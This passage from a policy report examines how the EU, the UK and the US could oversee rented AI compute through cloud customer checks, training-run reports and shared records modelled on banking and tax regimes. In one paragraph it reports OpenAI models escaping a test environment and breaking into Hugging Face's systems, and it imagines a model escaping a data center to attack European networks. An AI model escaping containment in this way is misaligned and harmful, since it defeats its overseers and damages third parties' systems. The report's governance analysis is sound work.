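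These controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the EU. The published account does not cover a Chinese company that rents the same chip in Frankfurt. The EU could try to control such rentals through its export rules, but it would need the member states' agreement. A safety measure would not need export law. The EU passed the AI Act as a law for the single market, and it could probably require cloud companies to report training runs in the same way. The division of powers therefore helps explain why the EU has no counterpart to BIS's November rule, but does little to explain why cloud companies don't report large runs.

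Disagreement about China also matters mainly for export control. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* finds that member states differ on China and that the EU has no clear, unified position. A rule like BIS's needs a list of restricted countries, and EU governments might argue for years about whether China belonged on it. A rule that only required cloud companies to identify large customers could treat all countries alike. The Atlantic Council also notes that the EU and the United States worked closely on sanctions and export controls after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the obstacle is probably China policy more than an inability to cooperate.

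American measures have made cooperation harder. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip imports to 17 EU members, and Science|Business reported in *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) that researchers feared for plans to train models on European supercomputers. The EU commissioners for technology and trade protested on the day Washington announced the rule. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* calls the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". According to the Atlantic Council, EU leaders also worried that the rule would undermine the single market, in which goods and services move freely between members.

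The next dispute came in June 2026, when the Trump administration told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models for national security reasons, with no exception for citizens of allied countries. According to the Romanian agency Mediafax, which cited Reuters, the European Commission accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission also called the order another illustration of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

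A company has to know which customers are foreign before it can cut them off. The American cloud proposal would have required providers to determine this for every account. European officials could reasonably fear that Washington would use such records against allies as well as hackers. The Commission didn't make this argument in June, but the concern may help explain why European officials would find it hard to trust an American promise to use customer data only for security.

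Relations were still strained in late November, when Washington announced new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also press allies to tighten their controls on chip-making equipment, including the machines that the Dutch company ASML sells to China. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," Šefčovič said the following week, on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He also said that Europe's existing controls had worked without leaks, according to La Prensa's *La UE pide a EE UU que no le imponga limitar exportaciones*.

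Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, more than a year before the Diffusion Rule, so distrust can't explain the Act's original design. A simpler explanation is that the Act regulates products. The Commission describes the Act's purpose as harmonising the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models placed on the EU market, and a company that supplies computing power to a developer isn't placing a model on the market. The later disputes may have made the EU less willing to borrow from the American approach, but there is no evidence that it was about to do so.

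### The United Kingdom's missing bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models. By March 2026 it had published neither a bill nor a consultation, according to an opinion article, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026). The government set out its plans for the new parliamentary session that May, and Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found no dedicated AI bill among them. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill either.

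A week later, on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a general AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes the committee's concern about the "scale and seriousness" of the threats AI poses to human rights. Such a bill could include training-run reports or customer checks, but the committee's call for legislation is not evidence that it wanted either.

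The British government relies on the AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models to which developers voluntarily give it access. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The arrangement therefore depends on the American government as well as on the companies. A British law might not have helped much, because an American developer would still have had to obey its own government.

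The British government could also get training-run reports from data center operators on its own territory, but these would reveal little about models trained elsewhere. Narayan said that much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy and security is being developed outside the country, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Ministers have described an approach that leaves little room for checks on computing power. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan told the House of Commons in May that the government was building up the AI Security Institute, developing a wider industry of firms that test AI, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use". Under that last principle, a hospital regulator would deal with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks, and neither would have a reason to ask who rents thousands of chips.

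By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers. Narayan also wants Britain to use its chip-design experience to develop AI verification, or technical ways to check that AI systems comply with rules. Some of that work might eventually help a regulator measure training runs, but the government has not attached a reporting duty to it.

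The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reached the House of Lords by October, would extend the UK's network-security rules to data centers. As introduced in November 2025, it would cover those with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage security risks, report serious incidents to their regulators and warn any customers an incident might harm. They would need a contact address to send these warnings, but they wouldn't need to know who owns the customer or what the customer is training.

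The government plans to amend the bill so that organisations must identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Polo points out that the duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that suffer an incident, not on AI companies. Either way, the government would learn of a dangerous model only after an incident or near miss, whereas a training-run report would come earlier.

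The nearest thing to a proposal for monitoring computing power comes from outside the government. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that a developer could use to build such a system. Large groups of AI chips are an obvious candidate. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and this one had no government backing. It is unclear from the published accounts whether cloud companies would have to identify their customers.

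### Refusal and silence

The following table compares what the EU and the UK have done with what they have actually rejected.

| Question | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers report very large training runs? | Yes, if they sell the model in the EU | No; the government promised a law on developers in 2024 but has not introduced one |
| Must cloud companies identify customers who rent AI chips? | No; no official proposal or refusal is known | No; no official proposal or refusal is known |
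| Must cloud companies report large runs? | No; no official proposal or refusal is known | No; a private member's bill would monitor "precursors" |
| What have officials opposed? | Chip caps on member states, discriminatory limits on access to models, and the MATCH Act | An emergency "kill switch" for AI models |
| Have they responded publicly to BIS's November 2026 rule? | No response is known | No response is known |

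Šefčovič's remark about controls between allies was about the MATCH Act, not the November rule, though he made it 11 days after that rule took effect. The EU and the UK may have raised the rule privately with American officials, and they can still submit comments on it. Britain has had less reason to protest than the EU, because the Diffusion Rule would not have capped British chip imports.

This silence is not evidence of approval, nor does it show that either government has refused to adopt customer checks.

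### Whether duties on developers are enough

A developer knows far more about its model than the cloud company does, including what data it used, what the model can do, how the tests went and how much computing power it used in total. If it splits a training run among four cloud companies, each sees about a quarter of the job, but the AI Act's threshold applies to the total. The Act's duty on developers also covers those that own their chips, a case that customer checks handle badly.

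The EU market also gives the Commission influence over companies that have no data centers in Europe. A developer of a leading model that hides a training run risks a fine based on its worldwide turnover, and possibly the loss of its European customers. Europe can therefore supervise models from California without asking any cloud company to investigate its customers. Duties on cloud companies would add little for developers that want to sell in Europe and tell the truth.

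However, a company in Singapore could rent 6,000 H100s in Finland for 60 days, train a language model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and offer it only to customers in Asia. The model would exceed the threshold, but the developer wouldn't be placing it on the EU market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

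The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market. A company may be covered if it uses a model in processes essential to a product it supplies to others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. Neither seems to apply here, although the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Singaporean company probably has nothing to report, and the Finnish operator has no duty to report in its place.

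BIS wouldn't necessarily know about the run either, because its rule applies to companies from restricted countries. If the Singaporean company had a parent in Shenzhen, the 6,000 chips would come to about 95 million TPP, nearly eight times BIS's threshold. The operator would then need an American licence, so officials in Washington could learn who was training a large model in Finland while the European Commission knew nothing about it.

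If the company later let Europeans download the model, it would have to notify the Commission, but training might have finished months earlier. That delay matters if a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the open letter to EU leaders, some of that year's incidents affected European computer systems. A model that escaped from the Finnish data center could attack European networks whether or not its developer planned to sell it in Europe.

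Few commercial developers are likely to train a leading model in Europe and then give up the European market. A state-backed laboratory might, as might a company that keeps its best model for its own research. The gap in the example is therefore narrow, but a government would particularly want to know about the developers in it. The gap is much wider in Britain, where a developer could train and sell the same model with no legal duty to notify anyone.

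The EU could close most of its gap by requiring data centers that rent out chips to tell the AI Office about any customer with enough capacity for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Few customers spend $35 million renting chips in two months, so there would be few reports. The AI Office could use the reports to check what developers declare about themselves. A foreign developer that built its own data center in Finland would still not be covered unless the duty applied to everyone who operates that many chips.

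## How governments could share customer and training-run records

If the EU made its data centers report their largest customers to the AI Office, the office would learn about the chips a developer rents in Finland but not those it rents in Malaysia. To see both, governments would have to combine their records, which works only if the records describe customers and chips the same way.

### Six fields

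Governments have not agreed on a format for such a record. A minimal version could have six fields:

| Field | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verified customer | Legal name, country and company registration number | A front company can pass the check |
| Ultimate owner | Parent company and its headquarters, with a reference to the people who control it | Owners can hide behind other companies |
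| Provider | The company renting out the chips, and the site | A reseller may stand between it and the user |
| Capacity | Type and number of chips | Covers only what this provider supplies |
| Period | Start date, end date and chip-hours used | The customer may continue elsewhere |
| Estimated training compute | Total FLOP, with the assumptions behind it | May include work other than training |

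Heim and colleagues say that customers can fake much of the identity information that providers collect but can hardly alter the billing data on chips and hours. A provider's records are therefore better evidence of how much computing power a customer rented than of who the customer was.

Egan and Heim propose that providers collect far more, including owners' dates of birth, home addresses and government ID numbers. Most of that can stay with the provider. A foreign regulator mainly needs to know whether two customers are the same entity, and a registration number is better for checking this than a name, which can be spelled in several ways.

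Governments that share a compute estimate should also share its inputs, because regulators may make different assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 34 percent of top speed. If each chip's top speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second, the customer would need only about 38,000 at the same percentage. One regulator could therefore calculate a total almost 60 percent higher than another's from the same bill.

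The provider would create the record when the rental starts, update it monthly and close it when the rental ends. In a colocation building, the tenant that owns the servers would do this. A reseller would appear as the customer in its supplier's record and file records on its own customers. All of them would report to a regulator in the host country, which would hold the records and answer questions from regulators abroad.

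A foreign regulator would state the purpose of each query, and the reply could leave out anything that purpose doesn't require. An export-control office mostly needs the customer, owner and capacity. A safety regulator also needs the rental period and the training estimate, but it needs only enough identifying information to add up each customer's rentals.

The threshold for keeping records has to be well below the size of the training runs that governments want to find. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, a customer could hide a run of that size by splitting it between two providers. At 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 320 H100s running for 90 days, the customer would need more than ten. Heim and colleagues think it would be very hard to find that many suitable providers without anyone noticing. But they had much larger runs in mind, and providers with 320 chips are easier to find than providers with thousands.

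### One customer in three countries

Assume that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

About 3,200 of these chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and about 32,000 would reach 10²⁶. Now suppose a Canadian developer rents 1,100 H100s in each of three countries for the same 90 days:

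| Host country | Chips | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1,100 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Japan | 1,100 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Malaysia | 1,100 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| All three | 3,300 | 1.03 × 10²⁵ |

Each host sees a third of the total, and only someone with all three records can see that the developer may have passed 10²⁵.

The split matters much less for export control. At BIS's rate, 1,100 H100s total about 17.4 million TPP. If the developer had a parent in Shenzhen, each rental alone would exceed the November rule's threshold of 12 million.

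The combined total does not prove that the developer trained one very large model. The developer might have run a chatbot in Malaysia, trained an image model in Japan and tested new ideas in Sweden. Even if all the work was for one model, Egan and Heim note that a project can use two to four times as much computing power as the training itself, because developers experiment first. The training might then account for only 2.6 to 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would also fall below the threshold if the chips ran at 30 percent of top speed.

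Training one model at three distant sites is also technically difficult. Each site trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites then have to combine their results. Chips in one building do this over very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer methods reduce the communication by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. Start-ups had already used such methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters across continents, although those models did worse on tests than others of similar size.

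Large companies have gone further with their own data centers. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that training across distant sites will become practical for at least some developers, who could then replace one cluster of 100,000 H100s with 20 clusters of 5,000.

Providers might recognise a split run from the traffic between sites, though Kryś and colleagues expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. A developer can also disguise the pattern. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, one of the start-ups' models, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen that interval. If three records match, regulators have good reason to ask the developer what it is doing, but not yet to punish it.

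The records would be little use if a run had no single customer. In "decentralised" training, as Kryś and colleagues use the term, many people contribute chips to a shared model without a central coordinator. If a thousand people contributed ten chips each, each person would fall far below 10²⁴ FLOP. No project had fully achieved decentralised training by mid-2025.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more general objection from a sceptic named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over the whole infrastructure. This objection seems too strong while the largest training runs still need tens of thousands of chips. But the paper also warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect such runs physically.

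### Common standards and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gets countries to make their banks keep good customer records, but it does not pass those records between countries. Experts from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work. In the current round of reviews, each country receives a list of improvements with deadlines, according to FATF (2026).

FATF can place a country with serious weaknesses on its public "grey list", and the country then commits to an action plan. The worst cases go on the "blacklist", and FATF may call for countermeasures against them. FATF's members update both lists three times a year, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026).

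FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024, and the government agreed to improve bank supervision, investigations and access to information on company owners. In June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete and approved an on-site visit. It removed the country from the list in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

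Grey-listing works mainly through how banks react to it. They take it into account when they assess risk, so foreign banks may ask more questions and take longer to process payments. Grey-listing does not by itself require banks to examine every customer from the listed country more closely (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026).

FATF has been much better at changing laws than at making them work. By 2022, 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, according to JD Supra. But Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reports that only 52 percent had the necessary laws for identifying companies' real owners, and only 9 percent met the effectiveness standard. In the least developed countries, reviewers rated effectiveness as low for 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed,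 according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

The 9 percent figure is a reason to doubt the reliability of the ultimate-owner field. If the Canadian developer had used a different front company in each country and no provider had traced its owner, the three records would not match.

Governments could review each other's oversight of compute providers, as they do in banking through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Reviewers could check, for example, whether Malaysia's regulator inspects providers and whether the providers' records match their bills. Chip exporters could ask more questions about orders from countries listed for weak oversight. The United States could hardly object to the principle, because it accepts such reviews in banking, where FATF adopted a report on the country in October 2026.

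FATF's slow pace would be a problem, though. Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on the list, long enough for a developer to complete eight consecutive 90-day training runs. Listing would also put less pressure on a data center that already has its chips than on a bank, which needs foreign partners every day.

### Questions between national offices

Most countries have a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The Egmont Group connects these offices and had 166 members in 2023, according to Egan and Heim.

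Suppose a Swedish bank reports unusual payments from a company in Singapore. The Swedish unit studies the report and sends a question to its Singaporean counterpart over the group's secure network. The Singaporean unit searches the records it can lawfully use and replies, possibly with conditions. The Swedish unit needs the Singaporean unit's consent before passing the answer to a prosecutor. Units can also send information without being asked.

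Computing regulators could copy the secure network and the consent rule, but a regulator would have to become suspicious before asking others for information. The Swedish, Japanese and Malaysian regulators would each see an established developer renting 1,100 chips, and none would have a reason to ask the others about it.

The size of the membership is weak evidence that the exchanges work, and there is little public information on how often replies arrive in time to help. The group does act on poor confidentiality, and in 2017 it suspended Nigeria's unit over concerns about its independence and its protection of sensitive information. It lifted the suspension the next year. But even a well-resourced unit's records can leak. In 2020 journalists published the "FinCEN Files", an investigation based on more than 2,000 leaked reports that banks had filed with the American unit.

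### Automatic yearly exchange

Tax authorities in more than 100 jurisdictions now share financial account records with each other without waiting until they suspect someone of wrongdoing. They do this under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published in 2014 to find money that people hide abroad from their tax authorities.

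A bank asks each account holder where they are resident for tax. If the holder is a company that mainly owns investments, the bank also has to identify the people who control it. Once a year the bank reports foreign residents' balances and income to its own tax authority, which uses a common format to send other governments the reports on their residents. Those governments compare the reports with tax returns. Before a country can receive data, reviewers check that it can keep the data confidential.

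*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that foreign deposits in offshore centers fell by a little over a tenth as the standard took effect. It also found signs that some money moved to the United States, which has its own reporting system and has not joined the standard. This suggests that automatic exchange changes behaviour, but that a large country outside the system can attract the people the system is meant to catch.

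The common format and confidentiality check that tax authorities use would also suit computing records well. Governments would exchange far fewer records, because few customers rent hundreds of advanced chips, while tax authorities exchange data on more than 100 million accounts a year.

The yearly schedule would have to change. Governments have until the end of September to exchange data for the previous calendar year, so a training run from January to March 2027 might not appear until September 2028, 18 months after it ended. Monthly reports could reveal the run while it was still going on.

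### Four ways to combine the records

Governments could answer questions on request, exchange records automatically, send them to a central register, or keep them at home and recognise each other's checks.

| Design | Secrecy | Speed | Cost | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query on request | Good, but each question reveals a suspicion | Days or weeks after someone thinks to ask | Low | Partners must search properly and answer honestly |
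| Automatic exchange | Weaker, with copies in several countries | Depends on the schedule | Moderate | Every recipient must protect the data |
| Central register | One break-in could expose everything | Fast once records arrive | High | All members must trust one body |
| Mutual recognition | Best, because no records move | Fast for customers, but nobody adds up totals | Low, apart from reviews | Partners must accept checks they cannot see |

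Mutual recognition works well for customer identification. If BIS accepted Japanese checks, an American server maker could rely on a certificate from Japan's regulator instead of questioning the data center about each tenant. Mutual recognition would do very little for safety oversight, because Sweden, Japan and Malaysia could each check the Canadian developer perfectly and still miss its combined compute use across the three countries.

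That total would be easiest to find with a central register, which Belfield's proposed international agency could run. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of chip production and sales, which would help inspectors check the customer records. If sales and custody data showed 10,000 chips at a site and the customer records accounted for only 6,000, inspectors could ask what the other 4,000 were being used for. Malaysia has requested a list of chip buyers, which would give it a small part of the same information. But anyone who stole the central register's data could learn how much computing power each large developer had and when the developer was using it.

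Governments that exchange records automatically have to decide who receives each one. Heim and colleagues suggest that American reporting rules could let compute providers report an allied customer to that customer's own government, perhaps on condition that the government shares some information with the United States. If other host countries did the same, Canada would receive all three records in the example and could add them up. The method fails if the home government doesn't take part. It also doesn't help American export control if a Shenzhen-owned customer's records go only to the Chinese government.

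Governments could get much of the benefit with less disclosure by matching records without showing each other their full lists. Each regulator would convert the registration numbers of customers and owners into codes. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggested for companies, would let the regulators see only the codes that appeared on more than one list. They would then send ordinary queries about those customers. The EU's financial intelligence units already use a similar tool to find shared subjects.

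Comparing customer lists looks like the best place to start. If the Canadian developer began on 1 March and the regulators compared their lists in early April, they could question it with almost two months of the rental left. Front companies would still hide some customers from this comparison, so the regulators would need to trace owners carefully and check one another's work, as FATF's reviewers do.

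### Trade secrets

From a record of 32,000 chips rented for 90 days from March, a competitor can estimate when a new model might be ready and how large it could be. The danger is greater if the government that receives the record also owns a competing AI company.

Trade-secret law does not usually prevent a company from giving a regulator information that a statute requires. It is harder to control what the regulator, or a foreign government that receives the information, does with it. Tax treaties require the recipient to keep exchanged information secret and to use it largely for tax matters. An agreement on computing records could likewise require secrecy, limit the records' use to export control or safety, and protect them from freedom-of-information requests.

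Companies may doubt such promises. Heim and colleagues point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges citizens and companies to help the intelligence services on request. They also report that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to make Microsoft give it access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts. An outsider can't easily check whether an intelligence agency has looked at a record that officials collected for another purpose.

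Competition law poses fewer problems if governments match the customer records. Cloud companies that compared customer lists themselves might violate American antitrust law. Egan and Heim find some encouragement in official statements that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but customer lists are more commercially sensitive. If each company reports only to its regulator, rivals need not see one another's lists.

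### European data protection and the CLOUD Act

The EU's GDPR protects information about people, so it covers the names of a company's owners and directors but mostly not company names, chip numbers or FLOP totals. Regulators could therefore exchange company details first and ask for people's names only after a match. The GDPR would still apply to some matches, because a coded version of a person's name can count as personal data.

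Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order for personal data from a court or agency outside the EU is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article does not rule out other legal grounds for transferring the data. If BIS ordered a Swedish provider to name a customer's owners, the provider would need more than the order itself. It would need a legal basis for disclosing the names and a separate ground for sending them outside the EU.

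An important public interest could be a legal ground for sending personal data out of the EU, but EU or national law has to recognise that interest, and European data-protection authorities interpret this exception narrowly. Monthly exchanges would need a firmer basis, such as a binding agreement between governments with safeguards for the people named. The EU's Data Act also limits foreign governments' access to some non-personal data that cloud companies hold in the EU, so even a record without people's names might need a legal check.

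A signed agreement might not survive a court challenge. Heim and colleagues recount that the EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Those arrangements covered commercial transfers, so they are only a rough precedent. An exchange limited to a few hundred companies and closed to intelligence agencies would be easier to defend.

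The American CLOUD Act of 2018 seems to offer a quicker way to share these records. It lets investigators with a valid legal order get data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. It also allows agreements under which investigators in the United States and a partner country can send orders directly to each other's providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements.

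These agreements would not support routine exchange of records, because an order must concern serious crime and identify a particular person, account or device. Under the British agreement, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. A regulator looking for every customer with more than 320 H100s cannot name a target in the order and usually has no crime to investigate. Hiding a large training run from the AI Office would not meet the British agreement's test, because the AI Act punishes it with a fine. The agreements also do not bind a Malaysian operator with no connection to the United States or its partner.

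Agreements that let investigators request records directly from foreign cloud providers could help once a match between shared records had led to evidence of a crime. If British investigators suspected a Singaporean front company of serious fraud, they could demand its account records from an American provider instead of waiting months for an answer through a legal assistance treaty.

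## Why no multilateral scheme has formed

The CLOUD Act agreements and the Gulf deals are each between the United States and one other country. No publicly known agreement commits three or more countries to make compute providers check their customers or report training runs. Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains, has issued two main declarations, and neither contains such a commitment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main export-control forum for technology with both civilian and military uses, does not mention one in its summary of 2025. The evidence that no commitment exists is weaker for the G7, the AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes, because they do some of their work in private.

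### Wassenaar and the other forums

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of items to control, then apply the lists through their own laws. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Japan and most of Europe. China, Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states are not members, though Singapore has adopted similar controls. The 2025 changes covered lasers, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among other things.

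Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement has to agree to a change. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, and members have no procedure for expelling Russia. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a Swedish peace-research institute, wrote in June 2026 that Russia had been vetoing new entries. Moscow would be especially unlikely to accept a rule like BIS's, since Russia is on the American arms-embargo list and the rule would restrict its companies.

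The arrangement also covers "goods and technologies", and renting out a chip's computing power is probably neither. BIS took that view of cloud services for years. All 42 members could presumably agree to add services, but they would first have to settle how to classify rented computing power, which American lawyers still dispute.

Wassenaar is still useful for discussion. SIPRI notes that members discussed controls on quantum computers and semiconductors there, and that some governments then adopted them on their own. In September 2025 the EU added items that Russia had blocked, including advanced computing circuits, to its control list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). But American officials have been less involved since March 2025, when the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to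 Wassenaar meetings.

The G7 could act without Russia, and its founding of the Financial Action Task Force is a precedent. The G7's best-known AI text, the 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, is voluntary guidance for developers. No Gulf or South-East Asian country belongs to the G7, so it would have to persuade host countries there to adopt the rules afterwards, as the task force did with banking.

The AI summits include many more governments, and declarations that so many will sign tend to be general. The February 2026 New Delhi declaration recognises that AI's promise is "best realised only when its benefits are shared by humanity", according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).

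The safety institutes are more technical, and their network could plausibly design a common report on training runs. Collecting the reports would be harder. The British institute, for example, has no power to demand a cloud company's records.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica has the most suitable membership. The United States launched it in December 2025, and by the following summer it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Members include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply parts of the chip industry, as well as host countries such as Singapore, Qatar and the UAE. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia are missing from the list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and Indonesia had not joined when Bean wrote.

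The *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions computing power and data centers, and its signatories recognize the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" against "undue access, influence, or control" of sensitive technologies. A barred company's use of rented chips could well count as undue access. But each country keeps its own policy, so a country without a customer-check law has no customer checks to enforce.

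On 15 November 2026, ten members signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. The declaration defines the technologies and infrastructure that members want to protect and proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience. That group could take up customer checks, although the declaration does not assign it that task.

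BIS released its remote-access rule the next day. Singapore, which had just signed the declaration as an "aligned partner", was now one of five countries where most buyers need a licence for advanced chips. The UAE, another signatory, got its exemptions through its own deal with Washington. A government could reasonably conclude that joining the group does not earn better treatment.

The EU joined the group on 25 June 2026, after the Atlantic Council had described it as outside it. Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission* reports that the declaration is not legally binding and leaves the EU free to regulate as it likes. The Commission also planned to seek confirmation that the EU would get advanced chips "without any export restrictions". That aim makes the EU an awkward partner for a scheme that relies on conditions attached to chips.

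On a trip to Washington, the Dutch trade minister announced his country's membership in Pax Silica and lobbied against the MATCH Act, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026).

Bean thinks Pax Silica is the best-placed group of its kind but finds few concrete results so far. The group's partners want investment and projects. One project, Pax Pass, would speed trusted shipments through Panama, and Bean suggests that its tracking data could help enforce chip controls. But Pax Pass would track only the hardware, not the customers who use it remotely.

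### License Exception IEC

The United States already has a way to reward countries for matching its export controls. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced a licence requirement for sending certain quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing items to any country. The bureau also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which waives this requirement for countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same items.

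BIS decides this item by item and keeps the results in a table on its website. Under the version of 2 December 2024, an American company could use the exception to send Japan a quantum computer, because Japan had adopted a matching control, but not a controlled metal-printing machine. For Japan the difference was mostly paperwork, since BIS presumes it will approve licences for close partners. A country outside that group would gain more from the exception, because BIS otherwise reviews its licences case by case.

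The list of countries that qualified for at least one item grew from eight on the first day to 14 by December, going by the dates in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). No country had to wait for the others, and Russia had no vote. CSIS describes the system as a de facto multilateral regime.

It is less clear that the exception caused countries to adopt the controls. Six of the first eight, including France, Britain and Canada, had updated their own controls earlier in 2024, before the exception existed. BIS says the controls came out of extensive discussions with its partners. In creating the exception, BIS may mostly have been recognising an agreement officials had already reached. Norway, however, introduced new controls in October and qualified on 1 November.

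A version for customer checks might look like this:

| | License Exception IEC | A possible exception for customer checks |
|---|---|---|
| What the partner adopts | Export controls on the same items | A law that makes compute providers verify customers and their owners |
| What BIS compares | Technical limits in two lists | Two laws, and whether providers obey them |
| What BIS waives | The licence for those items | The chip licence for that country, or part of the exporter's review |

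The middle row is the hard part. An official can compare two definitions of a quantum computer by reading them, but someone has to inspect Malaysian providers to find out whether they really trace a tenant's owners. Experience in banking suggests that many providers would do this tracing badly.

The last row is also a problem. BIS could offer Japan a waiver in 2024 because it had just imposed a worldwide licence requirement. In November 2026 it replaced the worldwide requirement for AI chips with narrower ones, as Holland & Knight explains. BIS no longer has a general licence requirement to waive for Japan, so the reward there would be less paperwork for exporters. The offer would be much more valuable to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil, where BIS distrusts the operators most. BIS could start with a narrow offer, such as quicker licensing for operators that the host's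 regulator had inspected.

The lack of a wider scheme has five plausible explanations, which predict different things. Technical difficulty alone doesn't explain why nobody has tried to set one up.

### Competition for investment

Host countries may fear that know-your-customer rules will drive customers to countries with looser checks. If so, each host will probably avoid adopting such a rule alone but favour one that also binds its rivals.

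Malaysia and the EU both want data-center investment, which gives them a reason not to impose customer checks alone. But India imposed checks on its own and kept the large cloud companies, and Malaysia announced its disclosure law without waiting for its neighbours.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand could have proposed a common rule through ASEAN, their regional association, but none is known to have done so. After the November rule, each dealt with Washington separately. No host government is known to have said publicly that it opposes customer checks because it would lose business, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Fear of losing business probably explains caution about strict rules better than it explains the absence of any joint rule.

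Since November, an operator that doesn't ask about its tenants also risks losing its supply of chips, which would cost it far more than losing a few privacy-minded customers.

### American control of the chips

Washington may see no need for an agreement because it can get what it wants without one. If so, it would probably seek partners when foreign companies could supply a restricted buyer and otherwise act alone.

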